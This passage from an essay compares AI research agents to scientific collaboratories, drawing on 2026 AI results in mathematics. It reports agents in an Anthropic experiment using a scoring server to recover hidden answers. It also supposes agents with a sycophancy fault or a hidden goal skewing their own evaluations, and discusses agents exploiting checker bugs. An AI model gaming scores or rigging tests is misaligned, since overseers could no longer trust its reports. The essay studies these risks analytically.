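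Agents have no careers to protect, but the people and companies directing them do. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the announcement raised questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians and about whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. The worm biologists had similar fears about rival laboratories.

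Career incentives could also make the records less honest. Many papers now disclose what the AI did, but Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, expects people to word these disclosures carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once computer science hiring depends on them.

### Where agents are worse than distant colleagues

According to the theory of remote collaboration, revolutionary science should come from people with different points of view. A thousand copies of one model add much less variety than a thousand scientists, and they make many of the same errors. So even if agents avoid the difficulties of working at a distance, they may miss the main benefit collaboratories were supposed to bring.

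Agents may also pursue the score rather than the aim, which affects the tasks that, judging by the history, are easiest to hand over. A clear task with a measurable result suits both a distant colleague and an agent because both sides know what counts as finished, but an agent can also exploit the measure. Agents in Anthropic's weak-supervision experiment used the scoring server to work out hidden answers, whereas most collaboratory users did nothing worse than not take part. Tasks with a score should therefore need more checking than we would expect from the history of collaboratories.

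Another difference is that an AI agent studying AI models is closely related to its subject, unlike an oceanographer working through a collaboratory. The history offers no guide to the effects of this. It has some advantages, since a laboratory can make as many copies of the subject as it likes and repeat an experiment exactly. But if a fault in training makes a company's models too ready to agree with people, an agent with the same fault might judge flattering answers leniently and report that the problem is small. An agent with a hidden goal would be worse, because it would have a reason to design tests that missed the goal. Researchers who evaluated their own collaboratories had a mild conflict of interest, but they did not share the faults of the software they were evaluating.

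### Contributors that improve within months

A collaboratory's software might change every year, but its scientists remained about as capable. AI agents improve much faster than scientists do, so findings about what they can't do go out of date quickly.

In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen gives an example from his own work. In 2016 he partly solved a problem about how quickly the odds of winning fall when players must win many copies of a quantum game at once. He later gave the rest of the problem to GPT-5.5, which made little progress. About a month later, he received an AI proof that started from his paper and went beyond the limits of his method.

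The theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs and verifying them. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years. In October 2026, after OpenAI had released several results without Lean proofs, he drafted a post about why theorems in his field are so hard to write in Lean. OpenAI soon released a Lean proof of the result he had named, and he had to add an update to the post, Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026).

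Predictions based on agents' present weaknesses may therefore last only a few months, while those based on the task should last longer. If two researchers can't agree on what counts as deception by a model, a more capable agent still has no agreed definition to work from, though it may be better at suggesting one.

### Mathematics as a counterexample

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems found new ideas for some of the best-known problems in mathematics, often with almost no human direction. Outside contributors had seemed likely to be least useful for new ideas, because scientists took less part in conceiving research when they were remote.

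On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems. The company said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Leech and colleagues report that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. It fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent. The full solutions cover about 6 percent of all the problems it tried. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

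Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with n true-or-false variables can be made true. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis, which dates from 1999, held that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. To refute it, one has to find a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the exponent in OpenAI's method grows roughly in proportion to:

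n × log log n ÷ √(log n)

The part that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n increases, so no fixed c can work.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, while writing 14 million tokens. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The website hosting the paper asks contributors how much of their paper they understand, and the answer given for this one is "some parts". Within days, two human theorists posted proofs that they meant to be simple.

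Proving the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate, took much more human direction. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November after months of work with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that, by his account, he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required its human guide's expertise. But nobody ran the same model on the problem without him. Claude had failed to settle the hypothesis in an earlier attempt that Anthropic described in August, but both the model and the amount of guidance may have changed since then.

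These results refute the broad claim that conceptual work benefits little from outside help, but not the narrower claim that this is true of ambiguous work. The Exponential Time Hypothesis has had an exact statement since 1999 and the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, so the models did not have to decide what to prove or persuade anybody that it mattered.

### Why proofs are cheap to check

Finding an answer can be far harder than checking it. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every possible group. But if someone hands over a list of 300 names, a computer only has to look up 300 × 299 ÷ 2, or 44,850, friendships. (Whether every problem with easily checked answers also has an efficient solution is the P versus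 NP problem, which was still open in early December and which Fortnow does not expect AI to settle soon.)

A Lean proof is similar, because each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Alpöge's proof has 17 million lines of code, and Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker accepted all of it in under 28 minutes. On the day of the announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page proof of a more general hypothesis, written without AI. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that an expert had been reading the 940-page proof for months. About eight hours after it was posted, several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

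Even a Lean proof needs some human checking. Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask: whether the formal statement means what people intended, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the checker. Computers can do most of the checking for the last three. People have to judge the first, but experts had already vetted the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis for Lean's shared library, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The communities certified the proof within a day.

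Mathematicians have also made the checker very hard to cheat. Some worried that agents would exploit its bugs instead of proving theorems. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not seen an agent try this unless asked to, but AI did help reveal a spike of bugs in 2026. He built a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness. Few alignment benchmarks have had nearly as much protection.

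Checking is much slower without a formal proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about a February attempt at ten research problems, acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In the October release, 42 percent of the problems had complete Lean proofs. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen others.

### Which alignment questions could take this form?

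Proofs could settle some questions about the systems around a model. Suppose a scoring server accepts ten submissions and returns one of 1,000 possible scores for each. Each score reveals at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of information, so ten scores reveal at most about 100 bits. A test with 1,000 random yes-or-no answers contains 1,000 bits, so no agent can extract all the answers from the scores alone. A similar proof could show that a program never lets an agent write to certain files. Both proofs would depend on assumptions about the rest of the system, such as that the agent has no other way into the server.

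Questions about a model's behaviour are harder to state. Someone must define deception in terms of the model's inputs and outputs before an agent can try to prove "This model does not deceive its users." If the definition is too narrow, the agent could prove the statement for a model that still misleads people. The difficult conceptual work would be writing the definition, and a proof checker can't help with that.

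A theorem can also be correct but not apply to the systems people use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm behind OpenAI's main result tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. That doesn't matter for refuting the hypothesis, which concerns what happens as the number of variables grows without limit. But a correct proof that an idealised AI becomes safe as its training data grow without limit might offer no assurance about any model a company can build.

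### What other histories would predict

Collaboratories are only one possible comparison. The table gives three others, with predictions inferred from how each kind of project works.

| AI as | What should happen | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| A shared database | Many people use the results without coordinating, but misread some that have lost their context | A database does not choose what to investigate |
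| An automated instrument | Results arrive faster than people can interpret them, and every copy has the same faults | An instrument does not look for ways to raise its score |
| A very large project, such as the Human Genome Project | Thousands of contributors succeed after agreeing on a goal and dividing the work | Alignment research has no agreed finishing point |

The database comparison fits the October release fairly well, since anyone can download a proof and use it without knowing how the model found it. It works less well for experiments. Jirotka and colleagues cite research suggesting that shared data should stay linked to the setting they came from, because people need to recall that setting when they reuse them. An agent's report that a training method reduces flattery would be of limited use without the model, the prompts and the failed runs.

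OpenAI comes close to the instrument comparison in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to understand them. The Riemann proof needs the same treatment. Its written version runs to about 60,000 pages (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true", and also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who wants his field to put less emphasis on producing proofs and more on digesting them.

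Instruments are also a better comparison than collaboratories for errors that AI agents share. Thermometers with the same manufacturing fault will agree with each other and all be wrong, so scientists test them against a known temperature instead of buying more. Researchers can likewise test agents on problems with known answers. Unlike a thermometer, though, an agent may choose its own experiments, and then it also needs the background knowledge that distant colleagues in collaboratories lacked.

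McBurnett compares the change in mathematics to the earlier rise of large collaborations in physics and biology. The comparison is useful mainly for work that people have already planned, such as formalising Fermat's Last Theorem. The Human Genome Project could divide up a genome because everybody knew what a finished sequence would look like. An alignment team could also divide a thousand evaluations among its agents, but it would first have to decide which evaluations would show that a model is safe.

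### Which predictions survive?

The prediction that unambiguous tasks are easier to hand over still holds, and the results in mathematics strengthen it. The prediction that early, conceptual tasks are the hardest needs revising, because models have supplied the central idea for problems that people had stated exactly. The remaining difficulty is deciding what to ask and what would count as an answer.

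Predictions about rivalry also still apply, with companies playing part of the role that competing laboratories played. Predictions about coordination between agents that serve different people apply too, because conflicting instructions cause trouble even when the agents are identical. The prediction that a lack of common ground will slow a team down now applies mainly to agents working with people, and less to copies of one agent working together.

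Collaboratory research gives too little warning about the risk of accepting wrong results from AI agents. Researchers mostly studied whether distant scientists would take part and could work together. Agents usually do take part, and they can return a convincing but wrong answer to the kind of clear, separate task that the history would lead us to give them.
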